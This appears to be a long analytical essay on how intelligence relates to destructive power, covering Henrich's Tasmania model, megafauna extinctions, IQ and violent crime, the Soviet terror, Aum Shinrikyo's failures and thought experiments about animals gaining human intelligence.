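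He uses a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, called a Gumbel distribution. With this curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N more skilled than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. People who copy the best person typically end up α below that level, but the lucky few in the long tail raise their average by εβ, where ε is about 0.577. Adding the three terms gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

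$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

If the result is positive the skill improves, and if it is negative the skill decays. A larger N helps because a larger group has a better best person to copy. More variation among learners also helps, since it produces more improvements as well as more failures, and everyone then copies the improvements. Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners:

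$$N^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

For a difficult skill whose copying loss is eight times the variation (α/β = 8), the exponent is 8 − 0.577 = 7.423, and N\* is about 1,670 people. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for any given craft. He starts from 4,000 inhabitants and leaves out children, the elderly and one of the sexes, because men and women did different work. The table compares these 800 learners with an invented figure of 4,000 learners before the sea rose, and gives the changes in units of β per generation.

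| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple skill) | 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| 8 (difficult skill) | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 (very difficult skill) | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

The same fall in population can therefore destroy a difficult skill while a simple one goes on improving. This fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. People in Tierra del Fuego needed 14 steps and seven tools to make a bone-tipped arrow, and a small mistake could ruin the arrow. Diving for crustaceans, as Tasmanian women did, takes courage and practice, but watching an expert probably helps less.

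N is the number of people learners can watch, which may be many more than live in one camp. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* adds that larger populations also contain more inventors. Chimpanzees have few individuals to learn from and few inventors, because their communities are small and hostile to one another, and skills spread between them mainly through females who move. If humans became calmer as they evolved, as the self-domestication hypothesis proposes, they could have spent more time near people worth copying.

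### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians had all the tools they needed. He thought hunter-gatherers make complicated tools where food is seasonal and failure is dangerous, and that people who often move have good reason to carry little. Henrich's best reply is to compare the Tasmanians with the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego. These groups lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals and birds, but they had bows, nets, fishing lines, sewn clothing and proper canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians.

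That comparison does not settle the argument, because Read would also expect people in a harsher climate to have more complicated tools. Mainland Australia is harder for him to explain, since people just across the strait had a milder climate but a far larger set of tools.

In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists disputed that population size explains changes in technology anywhere in prehistory. They argued that people in small societies learn mostly from parents and relatives, contrary to the assumption that learners seek out the best craftsman in the whole population. Without that assumption, the effect of population size can shrink or disappear.

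In 2004, Henrich considered what would happen if children copied their parents part of the time. He found that this slowed the gain or loss of skill but didn't change the critical number of learners a population needs to keep the skill. But he got that result only because, in his formula, children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. A skill that is hard to learn from an expert should also be hard to learn from a parent. If copying parents also causes losses, a population needs more learners to keep the skill, possibly far more.

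Comparisons of real societies also give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tool, from 13 among about 1,100 people on Malekula to 71 among about 275,000 on Hawaii. Among hunter-gatherers, other researchers found that the risk of going hungry predicted the number and complexity of tools better than population size did. Nobody has measured α and β for a real craft, so the table above illustrates the reasoning and is not evidence about Tasmania. Isolation probably made some skills harder to keep, but it is unclear how much of Tasmania's simple technology this explains.

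### The disappearance of large mammals

With only the tools of hunter-gatherers, humans could do more damage than any chimpanzee or killer whale has done. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two thirds of the world's genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than 44 kg died out. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths, sabre-toothed cats and the rhinoceros-sized marsupial *Diprotodon*. The percentages below are rounded from a widely used count by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and his colleagues.

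| Continent | Large mammal genera lost | When our species arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 88% | 65,000 to 50,000 years ago |
| South America | 83% | By about 15,000 years ago |
| North America | 72% | By about 16,000 years ago, possibly much earlier |
| Europe and Asia | 35% | Mostly within the last 60,000 years, but earlier kinds of human had lived there for more than a million years |
| Africa | About 20% | Evolved there |

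Losses were heaviest where animals had never met any kind of human. African elephants and antelopes had lived beside spear-throwing hunters for hundreds of thousands of years, and those that did not fear people left few young. Australian and American animals may not have feared the first humans they met. On this view, accumulated knowledge helped people reach these animals as well as hunt them. People needed boats to reach Australia and warm clothing to cross Siberia into America.

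Hunters could wipe out a species without wanting to or knowing it, by killing slightly more animals each year than the population could replace. As an invented example, suppose a population of 10,000 mammoths can grow by at most 2% a year, because females breed late and carry each calf for nearly two years. If hunters kill 3% a year, the population shrinks by 1% a year, and only about 66 animals remain after 500 years. Someone who hunted for 40 years would see the herds fall by about a third, and might attribute the decline to the weather.

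### Hunting or climate

The main alternative explanation is that the changing climate killed the animals or destroyed their food. In North America the two explanations are hard to separate, because hunters spread at about the time the ice age was ending. In 2021, a team led by the archaeologist Mathew Stewart compared dated remains of animals and people there and found that the animals' decline followed changes in temperature, not the growth of the human population. But the number of dated remains is a rough guide to how many animals or people were alive, and a few hunters might have been enough to wipe the animals out. Polynesian settlers wiped out New Zealand's moas, which were huge flightless birds, within about two centuries of arriving around 1300, when there were probably only a few thousand people in the country.

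Islands provide the best evidence against climate as the sole cause. Ground sloths died out on the American mainland around the end of the ice age but survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years more, until some time after people settled there. Most large mammals had also survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods that were about as severe. In 2023, researchers used the DNA of 139 living species of large mammal to estimate how their populations had changed. These populations fell sharply in the last 50,000 years or so, and the spread of humans explained the decline better than climate did. Dates estimated from DNA are imprecise, so this kind of evidence can miss short events.

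Direct evidence of hunting is uneven. Donald Grayson and David Meltzer accepted only about 15 North American sites as evidence that people had killed or butchered large mammals that are now extinct, and these sites cover just five of the about 37 lost genera. Supporters of the hunting explanation reply that few carcasses become fossils and that hunting may have lasted only a few centuries in any one place.

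Some newer evidence has strengthened their case. In 2024, chemical traces in the bones of a child who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago indicated that mammoth was the largest part of his mother's diet. A 2025 survey of early sites in southern South America found that, at most sites, most of the animal remains came from large species that are now extinct.

The evidence from Australia has weakened. For decades, archaeologists cited a cut on a giant kangaroo's leg bone as a sign of butchery. In 2025 a team including the palaeontologist Michael Archer, who had helped make that case in 1980, concluded that someone had cut the bone when it was already a fossil. Dates for the first Australians and the last large marsupials also remain uncertain by thousands of years.

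Humans and climate may also have acted together. At the La Brea tar pits in Los Angeles, large mammals disappeared by about 12,900 years ago, during a rise in wildfires as the climate dried and the human population grew. People light fires, and removing plant-eaters leaves more vegetation to burn. The pattern across continents and islands makes it likely that humans caused most of the extinctions, while climate determined which animals were already vulnerable. The evidence is strongest for islands and weakest for the details of what happened in Australia.

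### Humans compared with other predators

Modern hunting and fishing are easier to measure. In 2015 the conservation scientist Chris Darimont and his colleagues compiled 2,125 estimates of the share of a wild population that predators kill each year. Humans took adult fish at about 14 times the median rate of other marine predators, and killed large land carnivores at about nine times the rate at which these carnivores kill one another. Humans killed plant-eating land mammals at about the same rate as other predators.

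Darimont's group called humans a "super predator" and attributed the difference from other predators largely to the age of the prey. Wolves and lions catch many young, old or sick animals, because a healthy adult is dangerous or too fast. Humans with guns and nets can take adults at little risk. Only adults breed, so killing them harms a population more than killing the same number of young, many of which would have died anyway.

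Fisheries scientists objected that a high catch does not prove overfishing, since some well-managed stocks sustain high catches for decades. The figures therefore show how much humans take, but not that every population they hunt is shrinking. The comparison also measures the combined catch of everyone who fishes a stock against that of one other predator at a time, although several kinds of predator may feed on it.

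In 2023, Darimont and others reported that people use or trade about 14,700 vertebrate species, roughly a third of those they examined, and up to 300 times as many as comparable predators take. Many of these animals are used as pets, medicine or clothing rather than food. Another team hid loudspeakers at waterholes in and around South Africa's Kruger National Park and played recordings of lions, gunshots, dogs and people talking calmly. Animals were about twice as likely to run from human voices as from lion sounds. Because the speech was calm, the animals seem to have learned or inherited a fear of people themselves.

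A trawler crew can catch more fish than a Stone Age fisherman without being cleverer, because it has an engine, sonar and a nylon net. Other predators stop hunting when they are full, but the crew has a reason to keep fishing because the market will buy more fish than the crew could eat.

### Individual intelligence and shared knowledge

How much of this power comes from individual intelligence depends on the comparison. Nearly all of the difference in power between people today and people 30,000 years ago comes from accumulated knowledge and what it made possible, such as larger populations and new sources of energy. Human brains have not grown in that time and may have shrunk slightly.

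Tasmania provides a grimmer comparison, between two groups of people alive at the same time. Within about 30 years of the first British settlement in 1803, violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred, whose descendants still live in Tasmania. The colonists had guns, ships and immunity to diseases that were new to the Tasmanians. No colonist could have invented a musket alone, and none of these advantages required the colonists to be more intelligent than the people they killed and drove out.

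Individual ability matters much more to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee does not acquire human knowledge just by living among people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua at home beside their baby son. She learned to use a spoon and obey simple commands, sometimes sooner than he did, but in nine months she never learned to say a word. Individual ability is not enough on its own either, since a human child with no one to learn from would not invent farming.

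Henrich argues that cumulative culture results from both mental abilities and the size and connections of a population, and his equation shows how one can make up for the other. If learners became good enough at copying to lower α/β from 8 to 7, the critical number of learners would fall from about 1,670 to about 620. A population with the worse learners could keep the same skill by being 2.7 times as large. This trade-off depends on his disputed assumptions about who copies whom. It also has a limit, because adding learners doesn't help if none of them can copy at all.

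It makes little sense to credit, say, 30% of human destructive power to intelligence and 70% to culture. A hunter 13,000 years ago needed intelligence to learn how to make a spear point and track a mammoth, but the methods came from people who had died long before. Most of them had probably added very little, and none could have foreseen the loss of large animals on two continents.

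## Individuals and organisations: why the cleverest people are not the most harmful

Intelligence is easier to compare within one species than between species, because psychologists can give thousands of people the same test. People have roughly similar bodies, but some have far more money, authority and organised help than others. Men with convictions for violence score below average on intelligence tests. The people responsible for the most deaths have mostly been rulers, who needed others to do the killing. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had well-trained scientists and wanted to kill on a vast scale, but it killed about 29 people.

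### Test scores and violent crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked the military test results of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 to court records from 1973 to 2009. Military service was compulsory, so most men took the test at about 18. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. Violent crimes included homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson, but not sexual offences.

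Among the men in the sample who had brothers, the average score was 5.2 for those with no violent conviction, 3.8 for those with at least one, and 3.6 for those convicted of homicide. The 1.4-point gap between the first two groups is equivalent to about 11 IQ points. In the paper's conclusion the gap is given as more than a standard deviation, but by the paper's own figures it is about 0.7 standard deviations.

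Poverty or neglect could lower a boy's score and also make him violent, which would link the two even if neither affected the other. Adjusting for family income, single mothers and the size of the town hardly changed the result. But brothers share much more than that, so the researchers also compared brothers with each other. Their statistical model has this form:

$$P(\text{conviction}) = \Phi(a - b\,x)$$

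Here x is the test score, a sets the overall level of risk, b is the strength of the link between score and risk, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. The value of b was 0.19 when the researchers ignored family ties, 0.16 when they compared half-brothers who grew up apart, 0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and 0.10 for full brothers.

If a man has a 6.6% risk of a violent conviction, the average for full brothers in the study, then a man who scores two points lower has a risk of 13% with b at 0.19, or 9.6% with b at 0.10. Errors in the test make any link look weaker between brothers, but the test would have to be unusually unreliable to explain the whole drop in b. Something that brothers share, perhaps their parents' behaviour, therefore seems to account for part of the link.

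The rest of the link may not be due to intelligence either. An impulsive boy may do badly on tests and also get into fights, and brothers can differ as much in impulsiveness as in intelligence.

The study also misses every crime that did not lead to a conviction. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that violent men with lower scores are easier to identify and do worse under questioning, which would exaggerate the link. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a systematic review cited in *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* found the link in people's own reports of their offending as well as in official records. However, people may lie about serious crimes in such reports.

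These results show how often people do harm but little about how much damage they do each time, because a man who broke someone's nose counts the same as a man who killed three people. Court records also leave out most killings that a government orders, since its own courts rarely punish them.

### Patel's argument

In a May 2026 essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses why the most intelligent people are not the most powerful. He recalls defining intelligence to someone as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

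Defining intelligence as skill in abstract reasoning avoids this result, but under that definition the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel observes that physicists do not run the world, and he suspects that extreme power may be linked even more weakly to this kind of intelligence than to height.

Patel argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and they would obey a less clever president too. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea of how power works, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. Go players also have the same kind of stones and follow the same rules, whereas someone in politics may start with an army.

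### The Soviet terror of 1937–38

Over two days in July 1937, the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, approved quotas for about 23,000 shootings and 51,000 sentences of exile or labour camp, according to documents in the Hoover Institution archives. The targets were mostly "kulaks", a word for supposedly rich peasants that officials applied to almost any peasant who resisted them, sometimes only by trying to keep one cow.

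The secret police, the NKVD, carried out the arrests. The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* puts the total at more than 1.5 million arrests and 690,000 death sentences in 16 months, or about 1,400 death sentences a day. Commissions of two or three officials passed most of these sentences without a proper trial. Lavrenti Beria, the party chief in Georgia, complained in October 1937 that his prisons held more than 5,000 people still under investigation, and that prisoners who shared cells were helping one another refute the charges. The leadership let him set up a special commission to deal with the prisoners faster.

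The number of deaths is still uncertain. The table gives the economist Michael Ellman's lowest reading of the NKVD's figures and his adjusted upper estimate, both from *Soviet Repression Statistics* (Ellman, 2002).

| Deaths in 1937–38 | NKVD records taken literally | Adjusted upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shot in NKVD cases | 682,000 | 850,000 |
| Died in detention | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Additional shootings in other cases | 2,000 | 5,000 |
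| Died soon after release | 0 | 161,000 |
| Total | 834,000 | 1,216,000 |

The last category matters because camp officials sometimes released prisoners who were about to die, which saved food and lowered the camp's recorded death rate. The records list 644,000 releases in 1937–38, and the upper estimate assumes that a quarter of them had died by the end of 1938. Ellman considered the literal total too low and estimated 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths.

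The historian Robert Conquest had estimated two to three million. Ellman doubts this figure because it rests on memoirs, personal testimony and newspaper articles, which are often unreliable about numbers, and because Conquest's larger totals for the period are hard to reconcile with the censuses. But he acknowledges that, before the archives opened, Conquest came closer than the sceptics to the number of executions.

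Sotos writes that Stalin's brain was not superintelligent and could not have killed a million people if it had been in Switzerland. In 1907, when Stalin was a 28-year-old revolutionary, he helped to organise a bank robbery in Tiflis that killed several people, or about 40 by some accounts. Thirty years later he could order the killing of hundreds of thousands. He had become more experienced, but the difference was mostly due to the organisation that obeyed him.

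Nikolai Yezhov directed the NKVD during most of the terror, but he had less power over it than Stalin, who replaced him with Beria in November 1938. Yezhov's former subordinates arrested him the next year and shot him in 1940.

Stalin's case is weaker evidence that intelligence has little to do with gaining power. He read widely, had a good memory and spent years using his control of party appointments to defeat rivals, including Leon Trotsky, whom many contemporaries thought more brilliant. Working out what people want and fear is also problem-solving. Patel's point is therefore strongest for the abstract reasoning of physicists and weaker for skill in dealing with people.

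### Why the most powerful person need not be the cleverest

One reader replied to Patel that intelligence could strongly influence power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, desire for power and willingness to take risks also matter. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

Simple statistics support this reply. Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r. If someone's power is z standard deviations above average, then on average their intelligence will be above average by

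$$r \times z \text{ standard deviations}$$

Someone more powerful than all but one in a million people has a z-score for power of about 4.75. The table uses **invented correlations** to show how intelligent such a person would typically be.

| Correlation between power and intelligence | Typical IQ of the one-in-a-million person | People per million with a higher IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 114 | 171,000 |
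| 0.5 | 136 | 8,700 |
| 0.8 | 157 | 70 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8 between intelligence and power, about 70 people in a group of a million would be cleverer than the most powerful person in it. The absence of physicists from the most powerful positions therefore does not show whether intelligence is important. The estimate of 70 also assumes that power follows a bell curve, but real power is much more unequal because a country has only one head of government at a time.

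### Politicians, presidents and managers

*Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review that covers several meta-analyses, reports a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and leadership. At that strength, someone with an IQ of 115 would on average be a better leader than about 58% of people. This is a modest advantage, and few people in such studies have anything like the power of a dictator.

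*Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) also used Sweden's military tests to study the country's municipal politicians and members of parliament. Politicians scored higher on average than the people they represented, and family background did not explain the difference. But members of parliament scored below doctors, who have less power over the country. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, 2018) found a similar pattern among chief executives. The typical chief executive of a large Swedish company scored higher than about 83% of men, so roughly one man in six scored at least as high, and most of those men never ran a company.

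These results come from a peaceful democracy, where voters can remove politicians. A dictatorship may favour other traits, such as ruthlessness, but this is hard to check because few dictators have taken an IQ test.

*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) uses biographies to study leaders who cannot take a test. In Simonton's research on the first 39 US presidents, assistants removed identifying details from biographical passages, and other people then rated each man on a list of adjectives. Scores for "intellectual brilliance" correlated at 0.56 with 846 experts' judgements of the presidents' performance. The score includes wide interests, curiosity and artistic taste, so it covers more than intelligence. The experts judged how well presidents used their power rather than how they won it.

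Monarchs are a useful comparison because most of them inherited their power. Among 342 European monarchs, Simonton found a correlation of 0.67 between rated intelligence and leadership, and 0.23 between rated intelligence and morality. If cleverer rulers were usually crueller, the correlation with morality should have been negative. However, the raters knew which monarch they were rating, and may have given a famous king high marks for everything.

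Followers may also find a very intelligent leader hard to understand. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton proposed in 1985. According to the theory, a leader needs to be clever enough that few people in the group can find faults in their plans, but not so clever that the others cannot understand them. The best level in this theory is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average, so the best leader for a group with an average IQ of 106 would have an IQ of about 124.

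Researchers asked subordinates, peers and bosses to rate 379 managers, and had complete data, including an IQ test, for 171 of them. Ratings for good leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, but by 128, higher intelligence went with lower ratings.

The downward part of the curve is based on only about ten of the 171 managers, judging by the reported average and spread of scores. Everyone in the study was also already a manager, and those with unremarkable scores may have won promotion through other strengths that their colleagues noticed. This could make intelligence look less useful than it is.

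Antonakis and colleagues measured what people thought of the managers, not what the managers achieved. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* notes that in earlier research, groups with smarter leaders did better by objective measures. A very clever leader might therefore make better decisions but find it harder to win people's support, which is a serious handicap for anyone who needs thousands of people to carry out their orders.

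### Capable groups and the dispute over national IQ

Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Trevithick gained little power from his inventions, but Patel argues that a Britain with many people like him could build an empire and defeat less advanced states. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that social dynamics decide which individual gets power, but argues that communities with more collective intelligence generally succeed at the expense of others if they have the physical opportunity.

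Patel supports the point about groups by citing the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity. Jones attributes this to the ways intelligence benefits other people. In his view, more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, so even a person of average ability earns more there.

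The best-known national IQ figures come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, and other researchers have criticised them severely. For their 2002 book, Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of 185 countries, some from small or unrepresentative groups, and guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. Lynn put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the same literature with clearer rules for choosing studies and got an average of about 82. They also questioned whether the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Europe. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use the national IQ data.

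Other data also support Jones's argument. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries whose pupils did better in international maths and science tests had faster economic growth. But these tests partly measure schooling, and rich countries can afford better schools, food and health care. According to Simonton, IQ scores have also risen by more than 30 points in the past century, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. A high national score may therefore be partly a cause and partly a result of wealth.

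The British example has a similar problem. Eighteenth-century Britons never took IQ tests, and Britain also had cheap coal, a strong navy and knowledge from earlier generations. A country with many skilled engineers can probably do more, and therefore more damage, than a country with few, but national IQ figures are too unreliable to show how much of this difference comes from intelligence.

### Aum Shinrikyo

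Aum Shinrikyo had capable people, money and a common purpose, but these were not enough to make it one of the most destructive private groups in history. It began in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, was nearly blind and had failed to get into university. By 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan and claimed tens of thousands more in Russia. Some estimates put the group's assets as high as a billion dollars.

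Asahara recruited physicists, chemists, engineers and doctors, several of them from Japan's best universities. They were better educated than he was, and some were probably more intelligent, but they obeyed him because they believed he had reached enlightenment. This fits Patel's view that power depends on trust and authority. Intelligent people can therefore add to someone else's means of causing harm without choosing how those means are used.

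In 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all of them lost. He taught that the world was about to end and that only his followers would survive, and he came to want to cause the end himself. The group set up programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Its members released nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. Its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. In total, including the opponents and members it murdered, the group killed about 29 people.

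A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, interviewed imprisoned members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). In their account, Asahara's leadership did much to hold the group back. He gave important work to people he trusted, even when others were better qualified. Because the work was secret, the group could not hire or consult outside experts. He also moved from one plan to another, and his followers at one point looked into machines for causing earthquakes.

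Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reaches a similar conclusion in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares Aum with government programmes. She argues that scientists solve difficult problems by working closely together for many years, and that secrecy and interference from above prevent this. Even governments with large budgets got less from their scientists when they kept teams apart. In a group like Aum, a scientist who reported failure might also seem to lack faith.

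Stalin had little need to hide from the police, because he controlled them. He could use existing prisons, railways and guns, and his officers needed no scientific training. Aum had to build nearly everything itself while hiding from the state. When its leaders learned in March 1995 that police were about to raid the group, they prepared the subway attack within days, hoping to disrupt the investigation. The police raided anyway, and within months most of the leaders were in prison.

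Simple weapons can kill far more people when a government organises their use. In Rwanda in 1994, officials, soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. Local officials used radio broadcasts, roadblocks and their authority to recruit ordinary people, most of whom would not have killed anyone on their own.

Groups like Aum can still be dangerous. Japanese police were slow to act against a religious organisation, and Danzig's team found that Aum learned from some of its failures. The team compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most pulls of the trigger do nothing. With more time or a more competent leader, Aum might have killed many more people. Researchers have few comparable groups to study, so nobody can say how typical Aum's failures were.

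### Tacit knowledge

Aum's scientists could read textbooks and research papers, but these contain only part of what an experienced specialist knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the rest tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Someone can ride a bicycle for years without being able to explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner cannot learn to balance just by reading an explanation.

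Tacit knowledge matters in science too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded with written instructions alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had already built one, though such contact did not guarantee success. The scientists who had built a laser often did not know which of their habits mattered, so they could not have written everything down.

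Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing people who had worked in American weapons laboratories. New designers developed their judgement by working for years with experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing such weapons for long enough, part of the skill would disappear with the people who had it, and a later generation would have to reinvent it. This resembles Henrich's account of how Tasmanians lost difficult crafts when too few people practised them.

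The need for tacit knowledge helps explain why intelligence and a good degree may not be enough. A scientist's skill in one specialty carries over only partly to another, and a secret group has few people to learn from. An intelligent person can recover some of the missing skill by trial and error, usually faster than a less intelligent one. But each attempt takes time and materials and gives the police another chance to notice.

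People disagree about how long this barrier will last. As a technique becomes common, manufacturers build some of the skill into machines and ready-made supplies, so a student can routinely do what once took an expert. Polanyi's idea also does not imply that every useful skill must pass from person to person. Video can show movements that are hard to describe, and researchers have run a randomised trial to test whether AI models can help novices in the laboratory.

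## If other animals became as intelligent as humans

No other living animal matches humans at reasoning and planning, so we can explore what one would do with such abilities only through thought experiments. In H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a surgeon cuts animals into rough copies of people, and one of the animals kills him. Olaf Stapledon's *Sirius* (1944) is about a sheepdog with a human mind but no hands, whom men eventually hunt down and shoot. In *What is "Uplift?"* (2009), the futurist George Dvorsky counts both books as forerunners of David Brin's Uplift novels. "Uplift" is now a common word for raising an animal's intelligence towards ours.

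For the BBC Future article *What would happen if all animals were as smart as us*, Nuwer (2016) asked four scientists what would follow if every species suddenly became as intelligent as humans. They expected a war. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar said, "We'd all kill each other," and the behavioural ecologist Innes Cuthill predicted chaos.

Plant-eaters would do badly because they need most of the day to eat, and sharks and killer whales could not leave the sea. Lions, bears and elephants might briefly have the advantage, until people with modern weapons killed them. Alex Kacelnik, another behavioural ecologist, was confident that humans would win. Apes would be harder to beat, since they are strong and have hands that can use human weapons. But Josep Call, a psychologist who had worked on the tests comparing children with apes, thought apes could match humans only if someone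 gave them humanity's accumulated knowledge.

These are opinions that scientists gave to a journalist, not findings, but their reasons are useful. If every species is equally intelligent, intelligence cannot determine which one wins, so the scientists had to consider diet, habitat, weapons, numbers and knowledge.

It is easier to see what intelligence adds if the changes happen in stages. Suppose one animal gains human problem-solving ability, then its whole species gains that ability and language, and finally the species also gets access to human knowledge. The predictions of what the animals would do at each stage are based on **reasoning rather than evidence**, but the rough figures in the table describe real animals.

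| Animal | What it grips with | Lifespan if it avoids an early death | Number alive | Food and habitat | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Lips and teeth | 25–30 years | 60 million | Grass, mostly on farms | Very high |
| Chimpanzee | Hands and feet | 50 years | 170,000–300,000 in the wild | Mainly fruit, in African forest and woodland | Low in the wild |
| American crow | Beak and feet | 15–20 years | Tens of millions | Almost anything, including in cities | Low, though it eats our rubbish |
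| Common octopus | Eight arms | 1–2 years | Unknown | Crabs and shellfish, on the seabed | None |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Mouth | 40–60 years | At least 600,000 | Fish, at sea | None |

### One clever animal

A single horse as intelligent as a human could open its stable door, as some ordinary horses already do. It could also learn its owner's routine and time a fatal kick. People would probably take the death for an accident, so the horse might be able to kill again. But it could not hold a tool, and its size would make it hard to hide. It would also know only what it had seen for itself, like a human child with nobody to learn from.

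A chimpanzee could do more because it has hands. In 1968 an orangutan called Fu Manchu repeatedly let himself out of his enclosure at Omaha's zoo by picking a lock with a piece of wire, which he hid in his mouth. At a Swedish zoo, a chimpanzee called Santino collected stones in the morning to throw at visitors later in the day. Both had ordinary ape intelligence. An ape as intelligent as a human could wait until a keeper was alone, take the keys and perhaps fire a gun, if it had watched someone fire one. But it could not disappear into a crowd afterwards. When chimpanzees escaped from Santino's zoo in 2022, staff shot several dead.

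A crow weighs about half a kilogram and would lose a fight with almost anyone, but it might kill more people than the horse or the chimpanzee if it understood fire. Aboriginal people and rangers in northern Australia report that kites and falcons carry burning sticks to unburnt grass, apparently to drive out prey. An intelligent crow could do the same beside a town in a dry summer. Its own strength would hardly matter, because the burning grass would supply the energy. An octopus could not start fires under water, and it would live for less than two years.

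### A whole species with language

Language would let the animals plan together and build up knowledge over generations. Octopuses would benefit least because they live mostly alone, and a mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so she cannot teach her young. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, most cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) also do not show sophisticated social recognition.

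Dolphins live long lives in groups, but they cannot light a fire under water, so even with human intelligence they could not smelt metal. They could learn to avoid nets and damage small boats, as some killer whales already do without human language, but they could not follow the crew ashore.

Crows would have a better start. In The Naked Scientists' interview *Nicky Clayton*, the psychologist Nicky Clayton says that crows and their relatives have brains as large for their body size as a chimpanzee's. The University of Cambridge's *Humans. Dolphins. Crows. Chimps. Bonobos. Robots* describes one of her experiments, in which jays that did not know where they would sleep next hid food in a room where they had previously woken up to no breakfast. Crows also remember enemies. After researchers in Seattle wore a caveman mask while trapping some crows, both those crows and others that had never been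 trapped scolded anyone wearing it for years. If they had language, they could describe a person to crows in the next town.

Horses could do the most damage on the first day. If one horse in a hundred killed someone, a share invented for illustration, about 600,000 people would die, as many as humans kill in a year through homicide and war. But horses could surprise people only once, and they would have to agree on the day without any way to communicate over long distances. After that, they would be fenced in, dependent on people for food, and facing people with guns.

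Animals could also refuse to work, which would be a serious threat only where people still depended on their labour. In the autumn of 1872, influenza disabled most of the horses in North American cities. Deliveries stopped, and men had to drag fire engines through Boston by hand when much of the city centre burned down that November. A strike by horses today would stop horse racing and hurt farmers in poorer countries, but few cities would come to a halt.

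The neuroscientist Julian Keenan says in Gizmodo's *Which animal will develop human-level intelligence* that he and most of his colleagues would name chimpanzees and bonobos first, and he particularly emphasizes their self-awareness. Language would let chimpanzees agree on a victim in advance, which Wrangham thinks only humans can do now. Their first weapons would still be sticks and stones, and by Henrich's reasoning their small communities would be slow to improve them. They would therefore be a real danger to people in nearby villages but not to an army.

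### Access to human knowledge

Call told Nuwer that humans and other primates would be evenly matched if the primates had all our knowledge. This seems to overestimate the primates. Chimpanzees could fire rifles and type, though their short thumbs would make delicate work awkward. But they would have no mines, power stations or ammunition factories, and many cities have more people than there are chimpanzees. A population of 250,000 chimpanzees growing by 2% a year would take about 175 years to reach 8 million. Textbook knowledge would also not be enough to make reliable weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo found. For a long time, hostile chimpanzees would be more like a small guerrilla force than a rival power.

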